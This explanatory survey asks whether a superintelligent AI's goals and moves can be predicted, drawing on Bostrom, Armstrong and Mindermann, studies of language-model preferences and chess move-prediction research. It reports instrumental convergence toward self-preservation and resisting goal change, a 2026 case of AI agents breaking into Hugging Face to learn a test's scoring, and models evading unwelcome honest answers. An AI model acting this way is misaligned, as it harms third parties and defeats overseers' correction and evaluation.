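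In a comment quoted by Yampolskiy, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that one could predict the distant future by asking what the people who build the first superintelligence are likely to value. People will create superintelligences or become them, he reasoned, so they should be able to influence what these minds value. With advanced technology, the superintelligences could then make the world conform to their values. Bostrom thought that there might be fairly few plausible sets of values, and that for each set the world would tend towards the state that best satisfies it.

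This applies the reasoning of the airport forecast to history, and it has the same weak points. It works if a single set of values prevails, because then there is no equal opponent. The forecaster must also have the right goal in mind. Bostrom thought the builders might give a superintelligence values they didn't intend, but only through a serious mistake. If they made one, someone forecasting from the builders' values would confidently predict the wrong outcome.

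Bostrom made other predictions that require less exact knowledge of anyone's values. He doubted that there would be many independent superintelligences in competition, but if there were, some of their behaviour should follow from economic rationality. For example, agents that regularly pay more than they need to for energy will tend to lose ground to agents that don't, whatever either of them wants the energy for. This reasoning applies when there is no single winner, which is where the argument from values fails, though it is more useful for predicting how the competitors would trade than what they would do with the proceeds. Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. That prediction assumes that more matter and energy would help it achieve its goals.

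Michael Nielsen, a physicist, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. In his view, a prediction is useful if it identifies some futures as more likely than others, even if it isn't certain, and the laws of physics already rule some futures out. If relativity is correct, no intelligence will ever send a signal faster than light. People can also discover new limits without discovering new physics. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only principles known since the 1920s.

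Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. He now accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that were unattainable. Predictions from physical law are the most secure in the debate because they hold for every agent, whatever its goals or intelligence. That generality also makes them the least informative, since relativity, for example, is as compatible with a lifeless planet as with a flourishing human civilisation.

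Hanson objected to Vinge's analogy, in which superhuman minds are as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because goldfish can't think abstractly about anything. He thought a mind that can think abstractly should be able to understand at least the general nature of more capable minds, even if it takes a long time. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong version of his claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He could imagine a superhuman being whose conscious part was not much deeper than a person's but which had extraordinarily good intuition, because it drew on vast unconscious processing.

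Hanson's argument is persuasive about understanding, but it gives little reason to think we could predict moves. Deep Blue's programmers had that kind of understanding and still couldn't foresee its moves. Vinge's imagined being might be easy to talk to and still be just as hard to predict, because its decisions would come from processing that neither it nor anyone else was conscious of.

By then Vinge was defending only his milder claim, that progress would become less understandable. In *Singularity*, a message to the email list, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally, though Vinge still liked the word. Hanson found it hard to object much to the milder claim, which is also hard to test because Vinge didn't say how much less understandable progress would be, or to whom. Nine days later, on the list where Finney (1998) had posted his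 comparison with insects, Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle" and complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

Hanson had a practical objection to the word "unknowable". He thought it had become a mental block that stopped many clever people from thinking seriously about the future beyond a certain point. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to discourage others from trying. Vinge replied that if superhuman minds arrived gradually, it would be "a matter of life and death" that people speculated about them.

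## Is it easier to predict a mind's goals than its moves?

A forecast of the outcome works only if the forecaster is right about the agent's goal. Outside games, identifying that goal could be harder than predicting the agent's next move.

One reason to expect goals to be easier to predict than moves is that goals are shorter to describe. "Win the game" takes three words, but nobody could write out what a strong player would do in every position, which researchers call the player's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that a goal is usually a much briefer description of a task than a policy is, and that it holds up better when circumstances change.

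However, the goal is a short description only for someone who can take the planning for granted. Nobody can predict Deep Blue's moves from the goal "win the game" unless they also have its search program. The goal and the search program together generate every move, so they can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so. A spectator who only wants to know who will win can use a shorter description because they don't need the search program.

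### Three ways to learn a goal in advance

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggests three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want, even if people couldn't follow its thinking. They could look at what it was designed to want, at the human mind it was modeled on, if it was modeled on one, and at what is useful for almost any goal.

Prediction from design works if the designers can give the agent a goal that it will keep. Bostrom relied on this when he forecast the distant future from the builders' values. Deep Blue's programmers could make such a prediction because they had specified which chess positions it would prefer.

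Engineers would have a human template for a machine's goals if they copied a particular person's brain into a computer in enough detail. The copy might want what the person wanted, and might still want some of it after an upgrade to superhuman intelligence. Bostrom warns that the copying or the upgrade could easily corrupt these goals. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn from human writing, but they have no single template. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that this writing comes from many sources with different values.

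The remaining way to predict a mind's goals relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving one's technology and gaining resources. For example, an agent that wants to count the grains of sand on a beach won't finish if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal. Greater intelligence doesn't make predictions of an agent's moves more useful, but Bostrom expects it to make predictions of these shared means more useful, because a smarter agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

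Someone who found a giant alien machine could reason in the same way. Superconducting cables would suggest that the builders wanted to carry electricity efficiently, and hard metal pipes would suggest that they wanted parts that kept their shape. The finder could tell that the machine was well designed without knowing whether it was a weapon, a factory or a work of art.

But a thing can be useful for many goals without being worth the effort of getting it. An agent that wants to finish a crossword by lunchtime could use another thousand computers, but would gain very little by acquiring them. Bostrom answers that resources may become very easy to acquire. Even an agent that wanted only to make 32 paperclips might then use spare resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if it had nothing better to do with them. He allows for other exceptions. An agent with good advisers may not need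 to be cleverer itself, and one that arrives late may find that its competitors already hold everything worth having.

The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the think tank IEET, judged that instrumental convergence makes superintelligent AI "slightly more predictable". "Slightly" seems right. Bostrom himself says that an agent might pursue resources by a plan nobody had thought of, perhaps using undiscovered physics. A forecaster who expects the agent to seek resources still doesn't know which ones it will take, or from whom.

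### The intentional stance

People often predict what others will do from their goals, without knowing anything about brains. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. The predictor assumes that the agent is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to do what those beliefs suggest will best achieve its goals. Dennett contrasted this with predicting from the laws of physics or from a thing's design. Someone playing against a chess computer can't calculate the currents in its circuits or run its program by hand, but can assume that it will take an undefended queen.

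Dennett judges the intentional stance by how well it predicts, so a player can use it without deciding whether the computer really wants anything. The stance has two limits when used to predict a smarter mind. Assuming the agent is rational lets the predictor work out a particular move only if the predictor can also see which move is best. The predictor also needs some idea of what the agent wants, which is usually easy to guess with people because they want similar things.

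### Does intelligence limit what a mind can want?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If this is right, a predictor can't infer a mind's final goal from its intelligence alone. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and an agent could use this skill to calculate the digits of π for ever just as well as to cure diseases. He makes some small exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

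According to Bostrom, a very intelligent mind could still fail to discover what is worth wanting. He considers an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesday, and so would rather face agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. Similarly, Bostrom argues, even if there are moral facts that move every fully rational agent, a superb planner might lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

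This answer depends on a narrow definition of intelligence, and someone who counts wisdom as part of intelligence could reject it. But the narrow definition is the right one for predicting what a powerful planner will do, since a planner without wisdom can still carry out its plans. Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially any goals could exist, both as mathematical ideals that no real computer could run and as physical machines.

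The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. A predictor can't infer an agent's final goal just from knowing that it is very intelligent, but may be able to if they also know who built it and how.

### Can an observer read the goal from behaviour?

An observer might instead watch what the agent does and work backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this is not enough. They describe an agent by two things. Its reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the agent wants to take it. Its planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's skill and all of its mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, π, and has to find a planner and a reward function for which

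p(R) = π.

Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever the reward. So behaviour by itself never rules out any goal.

Suppose a woman takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. The obvious explanation is that she dislikes getting wet (a disutility of 1) and slightly dislikes carrying things (a disutility of 0.2). The table gives this explanation and four others that fit her behaviour equally well.

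| Explanation | Rain: take, leave | Dry: take, leave | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes getting wet and carrying things | −0.2, −1 | −0.2, 0 | The higher number |
| Likes both, but always chooses badly | 0.2, 1 | 0.2, 0 | The lower number |
| Wants to do exactly what she does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | The higher number |
| Wants not to do what she does, but always chooses badly | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | The lower number |
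| Wants nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Umbrella if it rains, whatever the numbers |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, the usual scientific approach to this sort of problem, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A few lines of code can construct any of the last three explanations from the woman's policy, so each is only slightly more complex than the policy itself. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy, because every explanation has to generate it. Reversing all the signs also adds almost nothing to a program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite.

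The sensible explanation of a real person's behavior is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to include the person's biases in detail. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give examples to support this claim, but no proof. Their measure of length also depends on the programming language, although they argue that any reasonable language would give the same result.

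The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly. Someone could therefore predict every move an agent will make and still not know its goal, so in this sense goals are harder to learn than moves. Not knowing the goal does no harm while the agent stays the same, but it matters when someone wants to help the agent or when the agent becomes more intelligent. For example, a chess player who loses every game may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. If she becomes much better at chess, the first explanation predicts that she will start winning, and the second predicts that she will keep losing.

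People often agree when they guess what someone else's goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Such assumptions may fail for a mind that isn't human. But someone predicting an artificial mind may have more to go on than its behaviour, as Deep Blue's programmers did.

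### Does training determine the goal?

Deep Blue's programmers wrote down its goals, but a language model's goals come from training, in which developers repeatedly adjust a very large network of numbers so that the model's behaviour scores better. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2025 that nobody can foresee what goals this will produce. They compared it with human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes. A liking for sweet food helped because sugar supplied energy, but those people's descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. Someone who knew exactly what natural selection was favouring couldn't have predicted this, because many different food preferences would have worked equally well for people who had no sweeteners.

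The comparison is good evidence that training for one thing can produce a desire for something else. It is weaker evidence that no one could foresee the result even in outline. An observer of early humans could have guessed that their descendants would enjoy food and sex and care about their children, and they still do. Developers can also examine a system, find a desire they didn't intend and train it again, which natural selection couldn't do. But Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that tests on a weaker system may not reveal what it will want when it has more options. For example, a test of early humans would have needed to include a sweetener such as sucralose to show that they would eat sweet things with no calories.

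### Do more capable language models have more coherent preferences?

Predicting a model's goals makes sense only if the model has goals that last from one question to the next. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such goals in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then repeatedly asked each model which of two states it would prefer, swapping the order of the options, and fitted a score, called a utility, to each description.

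The largest models had circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in less than 1 percent of sets of three options. A model that chose at random for each pair would do so in a quarter of sets. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their own highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Developers are unlikely to have intended some of the preferences. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one life in Japan about as highly as ten in the United States.

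These are mostly answers to hypothetical questions, and they may have little to do with what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first reproduced the earlier result, and their fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won, and varied whether the model had ranked that outcome high or low.

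Judges compared the entries without knowing which was which. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better work, because entries written after a plain instruction to make an effort beat the others 76.8 percent of the time. The preferences may still be real, since a conscientious person would write equally well for a charity they loved and one they didn't care about. But the preferences didn't help predict the quality of the work.

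The setting also changes what a model chooses. Trhlik and colleagues had five models make choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no other task. When the models ranked 15 countries on qualities such as culture and democracy, changing the setting made a significant difference in 37 percent of comparisons. When they chose between 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. That is enough to turn a rate of ten lives for one into about four for one, or twenty-five for one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and the small Llama 3.1 8B the least, so greater capability didn't make these preferences more stable.

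A choice may be better evidence of a model's preferences if the model has to act on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences, and their preferences were less often circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Given a choice between a shorter and a longer version of a task, the models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference also grew with capability. All 20 models tended to avoid questions if the person asking wouldn't welcome an honest answer.

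Wang and colleagues think training doesn't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. That gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support. However, the models came from ten providers and largely agreed with one another. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79 for types of question and 0.5 to 0.6 for professional work. A developer might not have foreseen a new model's preferences from its training objective, but could have made a good guess by testing other companies' models.

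Observing a model's choices can also be more useful than asking about its goals. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain results. These estimates described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

### Do they pursue anything consistently?

An agent can have a stable goal and still pursue it erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems tend to fail by doing the same wrong thing every time or by doing something different each time. They usually gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

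error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The model's incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model always picks the same wrong answer, to 1, when its errors don't repeat at all.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on problems that included science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. When Hägele and colleagues divided a model's attempts at the same problem into longer and shorter ones, the longer attempts were more incoherent, though about equally successful, so the rise wasn't only because harder problems take longer. Larger Qwen3 models were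 more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of future systems to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. Suppose one model has a total error of 40, of which 10 is variance. Its incoherence is 25 percent. A better model with an error of 10, of which 6 is variance, has an incoherence of 60 percent, even though its answers vary less. The problems also had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had aimed the models at the right target. They worry that if developers train for the wrong target, bias will make up most of the error as models improve. Their results are therefore weak evidence about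 the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

The studies of preferences and of errors can both be right, because a model may rank outcomes consistently when it answers with a single letter and still act inconsistently during a task that takes hours. Someone who knew such a model's preferences would have a poor idea of how any one long task would end.

### Working out a motive afterwards

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It reported in August that the agents seemed to have been mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

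METR inferred this after the attack. Either motive fits a wish to do well in the test, and someone might well have predicted that wish in agents whose training rewarded high scores. But they wouldn't have known from this that the agents would target Hugging Face, and they couldn't have told from the break-in alone which motive the agents had.

### When past behaviour predicts better, and when a goal does

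Someone who doesn't know an agent's goal can still expect the agent to do what it has done before in similar situations. Whether this works better than predicting from the goal depends largely on how far ahead the prediction is.

Suppose the drive to the airport has 40 junctions. One predictor has watched this friend drive many times and gets each turn right with 98 percent probability, independently of the others. If this predictor has to name all the turns before the drive starts, it has about a 90 percent chance of getting the first five right, but only about a 45 percent chance of getting all 40 right. A second predictor knows only that the friend is heading for the airport and reaches it nine times out of ten. This predictor knows almost nothing about the first five turns, but can be 90 percent confident that the drive will end at the airport.

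If the first predictor can watch the drive and only has to predict the next turn each time, the driver's habits are a good guide for the whole trip, as long as the roads are open. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people who build learning systems prefer them to learn a person's goal, rather than copy the person's behaviour, when the system has to do better than that person or work somewhere new. A more intelligent successor to a familiar AI system will often have to do both. It will find options that the old system couldn't, and the old system's record shows only what it did with the options it found.

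Over longer periods, the goal may also change. Bostrom expects agents to protect their goals, but he notes that people sometimes choose to change theirs. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. Developers also keep retraining their language models, and a new version may not prefer what the old one did. For these systems, knowing the goal is most useful over periods long enough for errors in predicting each move to add up, but short enough that no one has retrained the system.

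## How well do people and weaker programs predict stronger ones in practice?

Researchers can show by argument that a prediction must sometimes fail, but they have to measure how often. Most of the measurements come from board games and language models. None of the programs studied is better than people at everything, so the results are about gaps in ability within one domain.

Chess has the best data. People have played more than a billion games on Lichess, a free website that records every move. The site also gives each player a rating, a number that rises after a win and falls after a loss. The usual measure of prediction is move-matching accuracy, which *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) defines as the fraction of human moves that a system predicts correctly.

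### How often can a program guess a person's next move?

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether chess programs designed only to win, as most were at the time, also predict people's moves. They took Lichess games between players of similar rating and sorted them into nine bands, from 1100 to 1900. The average player on the site is rated about 1525. They tested each program on 10,000 games per band, leaving out opening moves, which many players have memorized, and moves made in a hurry. That left about 500,000 positions in each band.

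Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, chose the same move as the human player in 33 to 41 percent of positions, depending on how far ahead it searched and whom it was predicting. Leela, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, matched the human move at most 46 percent of the time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict the move a person would play, whether or not it was good. Each network was trained on 12 million human games from a different rating band. The versions they list had peak accuracies between 50.8 and 52.9 percent.

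Playing well and predicting well turned out to be different skills. Chess programs normally become strong by searching through possible continuations, but when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia do this before answering, its predictions became 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. A gap in skill also reduced accuracy somewhat when a network trained on stronger players predicted weaker ones, which people worry about less. The lowest accuracy for any Maia network, 46 percent, came when the one trained on the strongest players predicted the weakest. The network trained on players rated 1100 was at least that accurate when it predicted players rated 1900.

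Later programs have improved slowly. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared several of them on 884,049 positions from fast games played in 2022:

| Program | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Maia (2020), using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie (2024), with search | 55.9% |
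| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5's score is surprising because its developers never intended it to play chess. Six years of specialised work added only 5.5 points to Maia's score, and part of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Someone who chooses between two moves on a whim might choose differently tomorrow, so the best a predictor can do is name the more likely move. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy for weak and average players levels off at around 50 percent for this reason.

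### How often does a weaker engine choose the same move as a stronger one?

It isn't clear that Maia is weaker than the people whose moves it predicts. It may even play better, since a network that always picks the most common human move will avoid many blunders that individual players make. A cleaner test would use two chess engines of known strength and have the weaker one predict the stronger one's moves.

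Yudkowsky's method of guessing Kasparov's next move was to choose the best move he could find. In the same way, one engine's choice of move can serve as a guess at another's. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg recorded how often pairs of programs chose the same move in their test positions. The table gives the results for two strong engines, Stockfish searching to depth 15 and the best version of Leela they tested. Depth is roughly how many moves ahead an engine looks, counting both sides' moves. The numbers after Leela are the Leela project's own ratings, which are not comparable with human ratings.

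| Program making the guess | Same move as Stockfish, depth 15 | Same move as Leela 3200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 45% | 47% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 47% | 41% |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 69% | 47% |
| Leela 1000 | 23% | 28% |
| Leela 2200 | 35% | 48% |
| Leela 2700 | 40% | 62% |
| Maia 1100 | 42% | 57% |
| Maia 1900 | 46% | 63% |

The results for Stockfish predicting itself come closest to an experiment that changes only the gap in ability, because the versions differ only in how far they search. The shallower versions made worse guesses, but most of the decline had occurred by depth 5, and cutting the search from depth 5 to depth 1 lowered accuracy by only two more points. When weaker versions of Leela predicted its best version, accuracy fell more steadily, from 62 percent to 28 percent. These versions come from different stages of its training, and the weakest had learned little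 beyond its random starting point.

Strength mattered much less between engines of different kinds. Stockfish chose the same move as Leela 3200 in 47 percent of positions at both depth 1 and depth 15, even though the deeper search made it a far better player. So a low score doesn't show that the predictor is the weaker player. Two excellent players can disagree about half the time, partly because many positions have several good moves.

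The Maia networks did better still. Maia 1100 learned only from players well below the site's average, yet it matched Leela 3200's moves more often than Leela 2200 did. The reason isn't obvious, but Leela's and Maia's networks have a similar design, and perhaps both learned to pick out moves that look natural. A weaker version of Leela was therefore a worse predictor of Leela 3200 than a different program trained on many other players' moves.

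All these positions came from amateur games, and the engines were picking their own moves rather than trying to predict Leela's. The agreement rates therefore measure how well a predictor can do using only its own judgement. A program trained on Leela's games to predict its moves would presumably do better than any in the table.

### Are stronger players harder to predict?

According to Monroe and colleagues, weak players' inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict them, while strong players are more consistent but have reasons for their moves that are harder to work out. A better predictor can overcome the difficulty of working out those reasons, but not the limit set by inconsistency. Consistent with this, enlarging their network improved its predictions of strong players several times more than its predictions of weak ones. Showing the network the previous seven positions raised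 overall accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 percent, but most of that gain came from weaker players, perhaps because their recent moves revealed what sort of player they were.

For most of the rating range, consistency matters more, and stronger players are easier to predict. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested a medium-sized version of Maia-3 on slower games. It was right 51.9 percent of the time for players rated 900 to 1200, 54.6 percent for those rated 1500 to 1800 and 58.8 percent for those rated 2500 to 2800. Above 2800, its accuracy fell to 56.8 percent. The older Maia-2's accuracy fell further, from 52.0 percent in the 2500 to 2800 group to 48.5 percent above 2800, slightly below its accuracy for the weakest group.

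The turning point therefore depends on the predictor. *Otter* (2026) shows the same dependence at lower ratings, using a network that takes a game's history and clock times into account. Otter's accuracy rose from 54.7 percent for players rated up to 1600 to 56.3 percent for the next group and 57.1 percent for players above 2000. Maia-2's published scores for these groups were 51.7, 54.2 and 53.9 percent, so players above 2000 were already slightly harder for Maia-2 to predict than the middle group.

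Monroe and colleagues ask whether players above 2600 would be harder to predict even for a perfect predictor, or whether the drop in accuracy comes from a weakness in their own network. Carlson found two reasons to suspect the network. Maia-3's training put every game above 2600 into a single group, no larger than the group for any 100-point band below it, so the network had little chance to learn how a player rated 3200 differs from one rated 2700. Many of the highest-rated accounts also weren't people. Before Carlson removed them, chess programs and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules made at least 76 percent of the moves above 3000.

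Carlson then combined the predictor with a stronger chess engine, Stockfish. His program, Matilda, has Stockfish score the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely. A small network then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities using these scores and, in the full version, information about the individual player's habits. He tested both programs on 1.56 million decisions by people rated 2500 or more.

| Players' rating | Maia-3 alone | Matilda, with Stockfish and the player's habits |
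|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| 2700–2800 | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| 2800–2900 | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 59.8% | 64.1% |
| 3000 and above | 61.1% | 68.4% |

Matilda predicted the strongest players most accurately. Players rated above 3000 often find the best move, and so does Stockfish. These players are like the calculator in the earlier discussion of Vinge's principle, which is easy to predict for anyone who knows the right answer. Maia-3, which recognises patterns but doesn't calculate, predicted these players slightly less accurately than those rated a few hundred points lower.

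Matilda had also trained on more games by top players than Maia-3 had. To check whether this explained the improvement, Carlson trained a version without Stockfish's scores, and it hardly improved on Maia-3. The result for the top group comes from only 105 people and one preprint. It also involves a predictor stronger than the players, since Stockfish beats every human. None of these studies asked weaker human players to guess, so they don't show how well a club player would predict a grandmaster.

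### Accuracy at the moves that decide a game

Average accuracy counts every move equally, although many hardly matter. Under the error bound for copying, a predictor could be right 97.5 percent of the time and still lose every game if it played its own predictions. Real predictors are wrong far more often than that, and it matters which moves they get wrong.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every program predicted moves more accurately when one move was clearly the best, such as recapturing a piece. The programs also predicted good moves better than bad ones, which is a weakness because mistakes usually decide games between amateurs. The researchers therefore trained a separate network on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The network only had to predict whether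 the next move would be a blunder, not which move it would be, and it did significantly better than simpler methods.

Very strong players are harder to predict in positions where the natural-looking move is a mistake. Carlson examined about 49,000 decisions by players rated 2800 or more. In about 5 percent of them, Maia-3's first choice was, by Stockfish's evaluation, at least a pawn worse than the best move. The players avoided the bad move 69 percent of the time, so Maia-3's accuracy in these positions was about 31 percent, compared with an average of about 61 percent across all positions. For players rated above 3000, its accuracy in these positions was about 17 percent.

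At a rate of 5 percent, a copy that always played Maia-3's first choice would make about two such mistakes in a 40-move game, probably enough to lose against opponents of this class. Maia-3's 61 percent accuracy does not by itself show this.

These were also the positions in which Stockfish helped most, but only when the player found the move Stockfish rated best. Carlson measured prediction error as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the move actually played. When the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a mistake and the player found Stockfish's best move instead, adding Stockfish's scores cut this error by 41 percent. When the player made the mistake or chose a third move, adding the scores increased the error by about 4 percent.

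Maia-3 seldom left the real move out of its likely choices. Among players rated 2500 or more, the real move was its first choice 62 percent of the time and in its first five 95 percent of the time. The move fell outside the first 16 in only about one decision in 640. This is a generous test, because 16 moves are a large part of the legal moves in a typical position. Even so, a weaker predictor in chess goes wrong far more often by misjudging how likely the stronger player's move is than by leaving it out.

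Carlson repeated the experiment with Go, a board game with many more possible moves, using a network that imitates human players and a strong Go engine. The engine's calculations made no difference to predictions of amateurs' moves, but they reduced the surprise at professionals' moves by 1.8 percent for games from 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2 percent for games from 2025. Professionals began studying with superhuman programs between those dates. Since the two figures are statistically indistinguishable, the improvement probably did not come only from professionals playing moves they had learned from other engines.

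A famous unpredicted move came between those two periods. DeepMind had built a Go program, AlphaGo, starting with a network that predicted the moves of strong human players. The network was right 57 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent for the best earlier programs. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game, a stone placed unusually far from the edge, looked like a mistake to some commentators. AlphaGo won the game, and many of them later called the move brilliant. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000.

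The 1 in 10,000 figure estimates how likely a human expert was to play the move, although people often cite it to show how unpredictable AlphaGo was. AlphaGo chose the move because its search and its training through self-play rated it highly, and someone with a copy of AlphaGo could have predicted it. The figure does show how badly a spectator would have done by assuming that AlphaGo plays like a strong human. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 carries 13.3 bits of surprise, compared with 3.3 bits for the queen sacrifice that the club player thought had a 10 percent chance. A predictor that is right 57 percent of the time can still give almost no probability to the decisive move.

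Two games later, Lee won the fourth game with a move to which AlphaGo had also assigned a very low probability, and the program played badly afterwards. AlphaGo was the stronger player overall and won the match four games to one, but it failed to predict the weaker player's winning move.

### Can people tell what a language model will get right?

People who use a language model need to know whether it will do what they want, but they rarely need to predict its exact words. To study how people form such expectations, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people judging where else a model might succeed after seeing what it had got right or wrong. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of tests for language models.

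People generalised consistently, and Vafa and colleagues could predict their judgements with a computer model. But the language models didn't fail where people expected them to. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to use them for.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose people see a weak model make several silly mistakes, so they trust it with only 20 easy questions out of 100, and it gets 19 right. A stronger model impresses them, so they trust it with 80, and it gets 74 right. The stronger model gives them 55 more right answers, but its accuracy on the questions they gave it is 92.5 percent instead of 95 percent, and it makes six mistakes instead of one. If a mistake does twenty times as much harm as a right answer does good, people would have been better off with the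 weaker model.

The harm in this example comes from misplaced confidence, which a weaker observer can have about a system of any ability. The result is also dated, because GPT-4 is several generations old and people have had much more practice with language models since 2024. They may have learned where the models fail, but those failures have changed with each new model.

### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

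Another language model might be a better predictor than a person. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared models' predictions of one another with their predictions of themselves. For example, a model was asked to suppose it had been given the words "Near the summits of Mount" to complete, and to predict the second letter of its answer. If its real answer was "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". The model had to make its prediction without writing out any reasoning.

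Without specific training, models predicted their own behaviour poorly. GPT-4o was correct 32.6 percent of the time, only slightly more often than if it had always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They trained other models on the same examples, so that every predictor had equally good information about the model it had to predict. They tested all the models on sets of questions left out of the training.

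| Model predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama less well than Llama predicted itself, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's predictions stopped improving after about 10,000. GPT-4o also scored lower at predicting Llama than Llama did at predicting GPT-4o, but the two scores are for different sets of answers, so the comparison is weak evidence. Binder and colleagues chose models of broadly similar ability, and their experiment wasn't designed to test the effect of a large difference in ability.

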